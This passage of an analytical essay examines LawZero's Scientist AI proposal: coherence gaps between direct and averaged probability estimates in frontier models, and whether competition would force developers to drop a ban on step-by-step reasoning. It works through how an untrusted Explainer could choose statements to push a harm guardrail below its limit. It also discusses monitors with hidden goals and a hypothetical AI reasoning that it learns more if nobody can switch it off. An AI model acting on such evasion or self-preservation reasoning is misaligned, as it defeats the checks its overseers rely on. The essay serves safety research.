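The Explainer could instead have proposed that the drug breaks down quickly in the blood. If the Predictor gives this 0.7, with a 0.1 chance that the drug works if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, the averaged answer is

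$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25.$$

A coherent Predictor, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, would give 0.30 each time, whatever the Explainer proposed. The Explainer couldn't mislead it, but couldn't improve its answers either. Averaging can only help a Predictor that is somewhat incoherent, and the answers of such a Predictor depend on who chooses the statements. (Averaging over both statements would give about 0.50, which is less extreme but not necessarily closer to the truth.)

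*Latent Coherence* measures this kind of disagreement in seven frontier models. Each question came with records, such as a machine's inspection log or the past accuracy of a news source. In separate calls, the models estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden explanation, and the probability of the event given each explanation. The study then multiplied each explanation's probability by the event's probability given that explanation, added the results, and compared the total with the direct estimate.

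The table shows the gaps in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is the estimated gap after removing the effects of rewording the question. It gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the mean.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (uncertain) | 500 |
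| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (may be zero) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (may be zero) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, although nobody had trained them for the Scientist AI. But the gap was much larger when a claim combined several linked parts and the evidence was in words such as "usually", averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On fault diagnosis, where a single hidden cause explained the symptoms, it averaged only about 0.1 for both. Users would most want the Explainer's help with claims that have several linked parts.

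The averaged answer wasn't always better. Where Gemini's two answers differed by more than 0.5, the averaged answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the averaged answers had larger errors than the direct ones in such cases. In every model, direct answers tended to be inaccurate when the gap was large. A scaffold could therefore withhold an answer when the gap is large, even when nobody knows the right one.

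The models in this study reasoned before giving each probability, whereas the Predictor's neural network would give each one in a single pass. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, suggest that this difference matters. They invented classes of proteins and experiments with randomly chosen probabilities. After each result, they compared the models' beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler version of the task and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In the harder version, where the posterior has no exact formula, models that could run code approximated it closely.

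*Latent Coherence* found no sign that longer reasoning made models more coherent, so some reasoning may be enough. But if single-pass probabilities remain unreliable, the Explainer will be combining unreliable parts. LawZero hopes that training the Predictor for coherence will make up for this.

Even small gaps could let an Explainer manipulate the estimate, because it has so many statements to choose from. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, the direct estimate of harm is 2%, and the Explainer can find the one statement in 1,000 that lowers the estimate most. The estimate would fall to about 1.2% with a mean gap like Opus's and to about 0.45% with one like Haiku's. In the second case, a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. This is a rough illustration, because the study measured gaps across different questions, not across many statements about the same question.

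### Is this still a chain of thought?

In the supplement example, a network that read its own sampled sentence ended at 0.55 or 0.22, when the right answer was 0.275. The Explainer could instead propose the statement "a salesman wrote this text", to which the Predictor gives a probability of 0.1. Weighting the cases where the statement is true and false by their probabilities gives the right answer, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275.

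The Predictor treats the salesman as a hypothesis about the text and never has to continue writing in his style. Averaging over hypotheses keeps this one at its proper weight. Consequence-invariance also rules out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

However, each sample still involves self-conditioning, because the Predictor reads truth values drawn from its own answers. The narrower ban would therefore forbid this sampling. Averaging cancels the mistake of treating a guess as evidence only if the Predictor updates correctly. If its probabilities shift merely because earlier draws are in the context, as Kim and colleagues found in a small open model, all the samples can shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

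Calculating the whole sum instead of sampling would satisfy the narrower ban, but it wouldn't fix the incoherence. For example, the sums of 0.74 and 0.25 for the lung drug involve no sampling.

The Explainer is more exposed than the Predictor to the risks of an ordinary chain of thought. If it writes its statements the way today's language models write text, a character it imitates could control what it writes during a run.

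### LawZero's case for a less trusted generator

LawZero accepts that the Explainer may be less safe than the Predictor. In their non-technical account, Fornasiere and colleagues say they needn't hold the generator (their name for the Explainer) to "the same high safety standards" as the estimator. They argue that misleading or self-serving arguments do no harm as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them and must approve whatever the generator does.

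Their evidence comes mostly from the theory of proof systems, in which a verifier with limited computing power can benefit from the advice of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. For example, a dishonest prover can propose any number of false factorisations of 8,633, and anyone who can multiply will reject them all.

The analogy is weaker for the lung drug. A proof verifier follows rules that always or nearly always reject false proofs, whoever wrote them. The Predictor can only estimate how much a statement about inflammation should count, and its estimates come from the same network whose direct answer the averaging is supposed to improve. The Explainer can also skew the answer without proposing anything false. The drug may well reduce inflammation and also break down quickly, and mentioning only one of these can change the answer substantially.

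The Predictor can give a false statement a low probability, but it can't evaluate a statement that nobody proposed. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite work on AI debate, including the prover-estimator version. In an ordinary debate, an opponent could bring up a missing fact, but the Explainer has no opponent. Sampling several varied sets of statements, as a GFlowNet might, would make omissions less likely, unless the Explainer leaves out the same fact every time.

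### The reply from consistency

Bengio and colleagues argue that training should discourage misleading explanations. If a rationale looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements can't all be consistent, and the training objective penalises the inconsistency. The statements also affect how well the Predictor fits the data, so training should favour explanations that improve the fit. The Explainer therefore couldn't reach a harmful conclusion through steps that all look reasonable without incurring a penalty.

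This is a good reason to expect the gaps to shrink with training. In the lung drug example, the training objective would penalise a Predictor that gives 0.30 directly and 0.74 through the statement about inflammation. But the inconsistency alone doesn't show which number is wrong. Training could raise the direct answer to 0.74, or it could lower from 0.9 to 0.35 the probability that the drug works if it reduces inflammation, which would bring the sum down to 0.30. Either change would make the Predictor consistent for this statement, but at most one would make it right. Only the posterior minimises the full objective, so training on the data should eventually correct the error, but this may take a long time for a question with little evidence.

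Training also can't check every possible statement. If it mostly checks the ones the Explainer proposes, the Predictor may remain inconsistent about statements the Explainer rarely proposes. Those inconsistencies could then appear if the Explainer began proposing different statements after training, or if a user supplied unusual ones. The design partly addresses this by requiring the training objective to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, so that millions of ordinary queries don't outweigh a few inconsistencies there.

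Bengio and colleagues also concede that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model's answers to reflect the information it holds internally. The Explainer can only bring out what a sentence can express. A hidden optimizer could explain itself coherently while misjudging harm, and for this case they rely on their argument that such coordinated errors are rare.

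### What has LawZero tested?

LawZero hasn't published a test of the Explainer or of the averaging, judging by its own list of research in November 2026. The only experimental paper on the list examines whether language models can detect when researchers have masked part of their internal activity or added noise to it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales, so results may follow. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which explains the 2026 paper to a wider audience, leaves the Explainer to later posts and says that some of the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

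One of these assumptions is that statements keep their ordinary meaning. When an audience member asked after a talk which part of the research programme was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) answered that the meaning of latent statements might drift during training. "The drug is safe" could, for example, come to mean something closer to "regulators have approved the drug". The Predictor might remain coherent and its explanations would still look normal, but a guardrail would be relying on the answer to the wrong question. Bengio has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and suggested testing whether the statements have the same meaning in the Predictor as in an ordinary language model.

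The paper's guarantees of accuracy are asymptotic, meaning they describe the limit as data and computation grow indefinitely. They also assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that this is achievable and leave corrections for limited data and computation to future work. A developer therefore can't use the theory to work out how many statements or samples a hard question needs, or whether averaging would be as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought with the same amount of computation.

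LawZero could begin to answer this without building the full system. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on the Scientist AI's objective could also provide evidence. Such a model could answer the same scientific questions directly, by averaging, and with an ordinary chain of thought. Researchers could then train a second Explainer to push the answers in a chosen direction and measure how far they move.

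## Would competition force developers to lift the ban?

If an ordinary chain of thought did much better in such a test, a developer that had banned it would have to sell weaker answers than its rivals. That developer would probably lift the ban, because chain of thought is easy to add, it helps a lot with difficult work such as mathematics, and the leading companies already use it.

A few lines of outside code are enough to make an ordinary language model reason step by step. With a Predictor, the code would have to turn writing into a series of yes-or-no questions about statements. It could ask whether the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary, then halve the remaining options with each further question. With 100,000 possible tokens, this takes 17 questions per token, or 8,500 for a 500-token text. The network might answer these unusual questions badly, but the code could instead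 sample yes-or-no answers to ordinary statements, each of which takes one pass through the network. If the developer refused to do this, customers could do it themselves unless the developer restricted their queries.

In the figures Kaplan published, OpenAI's models gained 15 to 22 points on a capability index when the company trained them to reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public version of that index was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, a developer that gave up reasoning would fall 13 to 19 months behind, and would lose its lead if its closest rival was less than a year behind. The conversion is rough because the two versions of the index differ. It probably understates the delay from a strict ban, since models without this training can still write out steps in their answers.

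*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from late 2024 reacting to OpenAI's o1 and o3, expresses the hope that companies would stick to language modelling and not use reinforcement learning to make models much more capable. Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba released reasoning models within about a year of o1. In the abstract of *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes the rapid rise in what AI agents can do partly to this kind of slow, deliberate thinking and to the commercial value of automating human work. But none of these companies had a ban to lift, so their choices show what developers do when nothing stops them from adding step-by-step reasoning. They are weaker evidence about a developer that has promised not to add it.

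### Choosing what to compute next

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that competition will favour agents over tools, which only supply information for people to act on. Part of the argument is that a system that can choose which computations to run, and for how long, will give better answers than one that can't.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions need one pass each and the other 100 need 200 passes each. A system that decides how long to work on each question uses 20,900 passes. A system that gives every question 200 passes uses 200,000, and one that gives every question a single pass fails on the hardest 100.

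Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. Likewise, a predictor that is allowed to write out steps can skip them. This assumes it learns when to stop reasoning, which today's models don't always do. For example, Chegini and colleagues tested a guardrail that, at a strict setting, caught fewer harmful items when it reasoned first.

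Several of Gwern's examples don't count against a ban, because a network can still choose which parts of its input to focus on within a single pass, and a developer can still let software choose the training data before anyone asks a question. The strict ban prevents the network from choosing how long to work and what to do next based on the last result. The narrower ban still lets a looped network choose how long to work, so Gwern's argument is much weaker against that ban.

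A person could choose the steps instead, but Gwern points out that people slow such systems down. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, faster software cannot make the whole system more than twice as fast. If a scientist takes a minute to choose each question for a predictor that answers in a second, making the predictor instantaneous would save less than 2% of the time, while having software choose the questions instantly would save more than 98%. The better the predictor gets, the more a rival gains by automating the choice of questions.

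### Inventing a new idea

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that an AI can't invent important concepts unless it chooses its own thoughts and learns which ones helped. They compare invention to winning a video game because each thought can lead to many others, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, and it is often clear only in hindsight which early thoughts were useful. For example, an AI helping to design a microscope might notice that an unfamiliar branch of mathematics could apply to lenses. It would then have to make it a temporary goal to learn that mathematics and judge whether to continue.

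On this view, outside direction fails when it matters most. Nobody could have given Claude Shannon the steps for inventing information entropy in 1948, because nobody had thought of the concept. The same researchers consider it dangerous for an AI to learn this way, by pursuing temporary goals in order to understand something, because it might also conclude that it will understand more if nobody can switch it off.

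*reinforcement learning agency and taste* describes a chain of thought as exploration in which the model has chosen every token. When a chain succeeds, training reinforces all of it, including how the model framed the problem. Developers now train reasoning models in roughly this way. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also chose many of their own steps, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that invention requires this.

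The argument is also mainly about learning, so a company could keep the ban in its product and still run the loop in its laboratory to find new concepts. The product would lag on any question that needed a new concept until the company retrained it.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of this. They say that any agency the system needs, such as for creative thought, should go into explicit code that people can audit and the Predictor can block. But fixed code can hardly capture the judgement of which thoughts are worth pursuing. In their design, much of that judgement comes from the Explainer, a trained network that people can't audit as they would audit code.

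### A forecast from 2023

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant predicted that the gap between immediate answers and answers reached through chains of thought, tools or decomposition would keep growing. The participant also predicted that models would get better at answering any fixed set of questions immediately.

The first prediction looks right so far. In 2025, turning off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode lowered its AIME score by about three times as many points as earlier models lost on average without step-by-step reasoning in the mathematics studies that Sprague and colleagues collected. Because the tests differ, this comparison is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss fits the second prediction.

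The same participant gave a 50% chance that decomposition would help about as much as a chain of thought, even when each part of the system sees only its own piece of the problem. That hasn't clearly happened. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, separate contexts kept only part of the gain from written reasoning, and the Hanoi system still used a short chain of thought for every move. The participant also thought that models' skill at step-by-step reasoning came almost entirely from copying people. That may have been true in 2023, but developers have since improved that skill greatly with reinforcement learning.

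If both trends continue, a ban will become less of a disadvantage for companies that sell answers to familiar questions and more of one for companies that compete on the hardest work their models can do, which include most of the leading ones.

### Could a restricted system be just as good?

Bengio doesn't expect safety to reduce capability much. He told 80,000 Hours that training a Scientist AI should cost about as much as training a current model, since it can use the same kinds of network and training methods. Only the training objective and data processing would change. With equal data and computation, he expects it to be more capable than a current model.

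He gives two main reasons. The Scientist AI has to break its arguments into statements that it can judge separately, as in a mathematical proof. An ordinary chain of thought, by contrast, can contain nonsense that happens to pass the tests used in training. The Scientist AI also looks for causes, which should make it more reliable in new situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change.

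Wiblin was sceptical and asked why the companies weren't investing in the approach if it was so promising. Bengio replied that they probably didn't understand it, because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thought competition left them little attention for anything except small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to try something different, and Bengio found this plausible.

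Bengio's first reason supports structured reasoning, so it does not justify a strict ban. If he is right, a developer gives up an advantage by making the Predictor answer immediately. His prediction is also untested. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on assumptions separate from those behind their safety argument, so the system could be safe but uncompetitive.

Even a fair comparison will be difficult. Bengio wants to fine-tune existing models on the Scientist AI objective and show that they become more honest without losing capability. But LawZero found that a little fine-tuning on anything lowered the scores of most open models it tried, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. So a drop in scores wouldn't necessarily mean that the new objective had made the model less capable.

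Some critics of the Scientist AI argue that a system that only studies existing data will always trail systems that seek out their own, because data without experiments or prior assumptions can't show what causes what. Bengio answers that the Predictor can learn from records of experiments and of what other agents did, and can estimate which new experiment would be most informative. This is a reasonable answer for a scientist who has months between experiments. It helps less when an AI has to run a program, read the result and immediately decide what to try next, because each result adds another step to a long chain.

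Another reply to the critics is that a model gets most of its intelligence from prediction on fixed data, so the part that acts or chooses steps can be fairly small. That would make it practical to keep a plain predictor at the centre, but it would also make the loop easier to add, because a rival could buy or build the same predictor and write the small part itself.

### Paying for honesty

Customers might buy a guardrail because they trust it, even if other systems are better at mathematics. Bengio describes two kinds of monitor in use today: small classifiers, which cost little to run but have blind spots a clever agent could find, and full-scale language models, which are harder to fool but may have hidden goals. A Scientist AI is supposed to be as hard to fool as a full-scale model, with an honesty that neither its makers nor the monitored agent can corrupt.

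Such a guardrail would need much less computation if it answered in a single pass. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens and a guardrail of the same size reads them once. Each token goes through each network once, so the guardrail roughly doubles the computation. If the guardrail also writes 10,000 tokens before answering, the total is roughly three times what the agent uses alone.

However, one recent choice suggests that companies care more about a monitor's ability than its independence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that Anthropic had tried several models as monitors for its Mythos model and chosen Mythos itself because it was the smartest. Wiblin saw a contradiction in trusting Mythos to watch Mythos, and argued that even a less intelligent monitor would be useful if it were built differently. The example also shows that a leading company will pay to run its best model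 a second time for safety, but not that it would accept a weaker product.

When LawZero launched, Bengio said that a guardrail should be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Such agents reason at length, so a single-pass guardrail of similar size would probably fall short of that standard on long or obscure programs. Developers could therefore face pressure to lift the ban to keep up with the agents, even if no rival sold a better guardrail.

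### Could a law hold the ban in place?

A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. An inspector could check compliance with a strict ban by reading the code that runs the network and confirming that no output goes back in, which is far easier than checking whether the network has goals. But customers could use their own computers to feed the output back in, so the law would have to cover customers too.

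Governments also compete. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they hesitate to regulate, just as companies hesitate to slow down, because they fear giving rivals an advantage. He thinks regulation would be much easier if someone demonstrated a safe way to build capable AI. He also proposes a treaty, with verification, under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

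Competition makes a strict ban harder to pass into law than a looser rule, because lawmakers would be asking their own companies to give up a large advantage in mathematics and science. A rule that covered only certain uses, such as monitors for critical systems, would limit capabilities less and might be more likely to pass.

Gwern expects regulation and fear of disaster to slow the spread of agents, or even stop it in places, but not to remove the competitive pressure to use them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the US military's insistence that it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The military's promise concerned human control rather than reasoning, but it is a useful precedent because it limited the military's capabilities and weakened while rivals were advancing.

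### $35 million against $100 billion

LawZero is much poorer than the companies it hopes to influence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists, while Wiblin put its competitors' resources at around $100 billion. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The money will pay for dedicated computing in Canada and an office in Berlin (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

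Even the larger sum is only about 0.3% of $100 billion, and less once converted from Canadian dollars. Bengio called hundreds of millions "peanuts" by the standards of the leading companies, but thinks it is enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, which he hopes companies or governments will provide once they see the results. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

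A strict ban is even less attractive to a developer that can't afford the largest training run, because extra thinking time can partly make up for less training, as it did in Jones's experiments with Hex. How much training it could replace in science is unknown.

LawZero is a nonprofit and doesn't have to win customers, so it could keep a safety rule that reduces capability for longer than a company could. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose this structure to protect itself from market and government pressures. But its plan depends on companies or governments eventually adopting the design at full scale, so competition would still affect what it can achieve.

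### Dropped, confined or replaced

The ban is most likely to disappear from general-purpose assistants and agents. Their developers compete on long, difficult tasks, and would probably lose many customers if they were delayed by a year or more.

The ban could survive for tasks such as screening short messages, where speed and price matter and long reasoning adds little. It would barely reduce performance there, but it would also change very little, since most developers would choose a single pass anyway. A formal ban would matter mainly to customers who want a guarantee that the developer won't quietly add reasoning later.

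The third possibility is a constrained loop, which lets the system reason in steps but restricts what the steps can contain and how training rewards them. LawZero's design is closest to this option. The next stage of Bengio's programme is an agent built on the Predictor. In the interview, he explained that people want agents and are building them, and that a predictor alone doesn't meet that demand.

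LawZero never had a strict ban on step-by-step reasoning, so competition did not force it to lift one. Bengio and colleagues already wanted time for explanations and proofs in 2025. Bengio's talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), presented non-agentic AI as the start of a path towards safe agents. The design therefore suggests that some of the people most worried about hidden goals still consider step-by-step reasoning worth having, more than it suggests that they gave in to competition.

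Competition could still push developers to remove a constrained loop's restrictions one at a time. For example, a developer could cut the computation by 99% by drawing one sample instead of 100 and treating it as the answer. The system would then rely on its own random guesses, much as an ordinary chain of thought does. Its output would look the same, with the same kind of statements and a probability at the end. A customer could detect the change by asking the same question several times, because answers based on single samples would vary much more.
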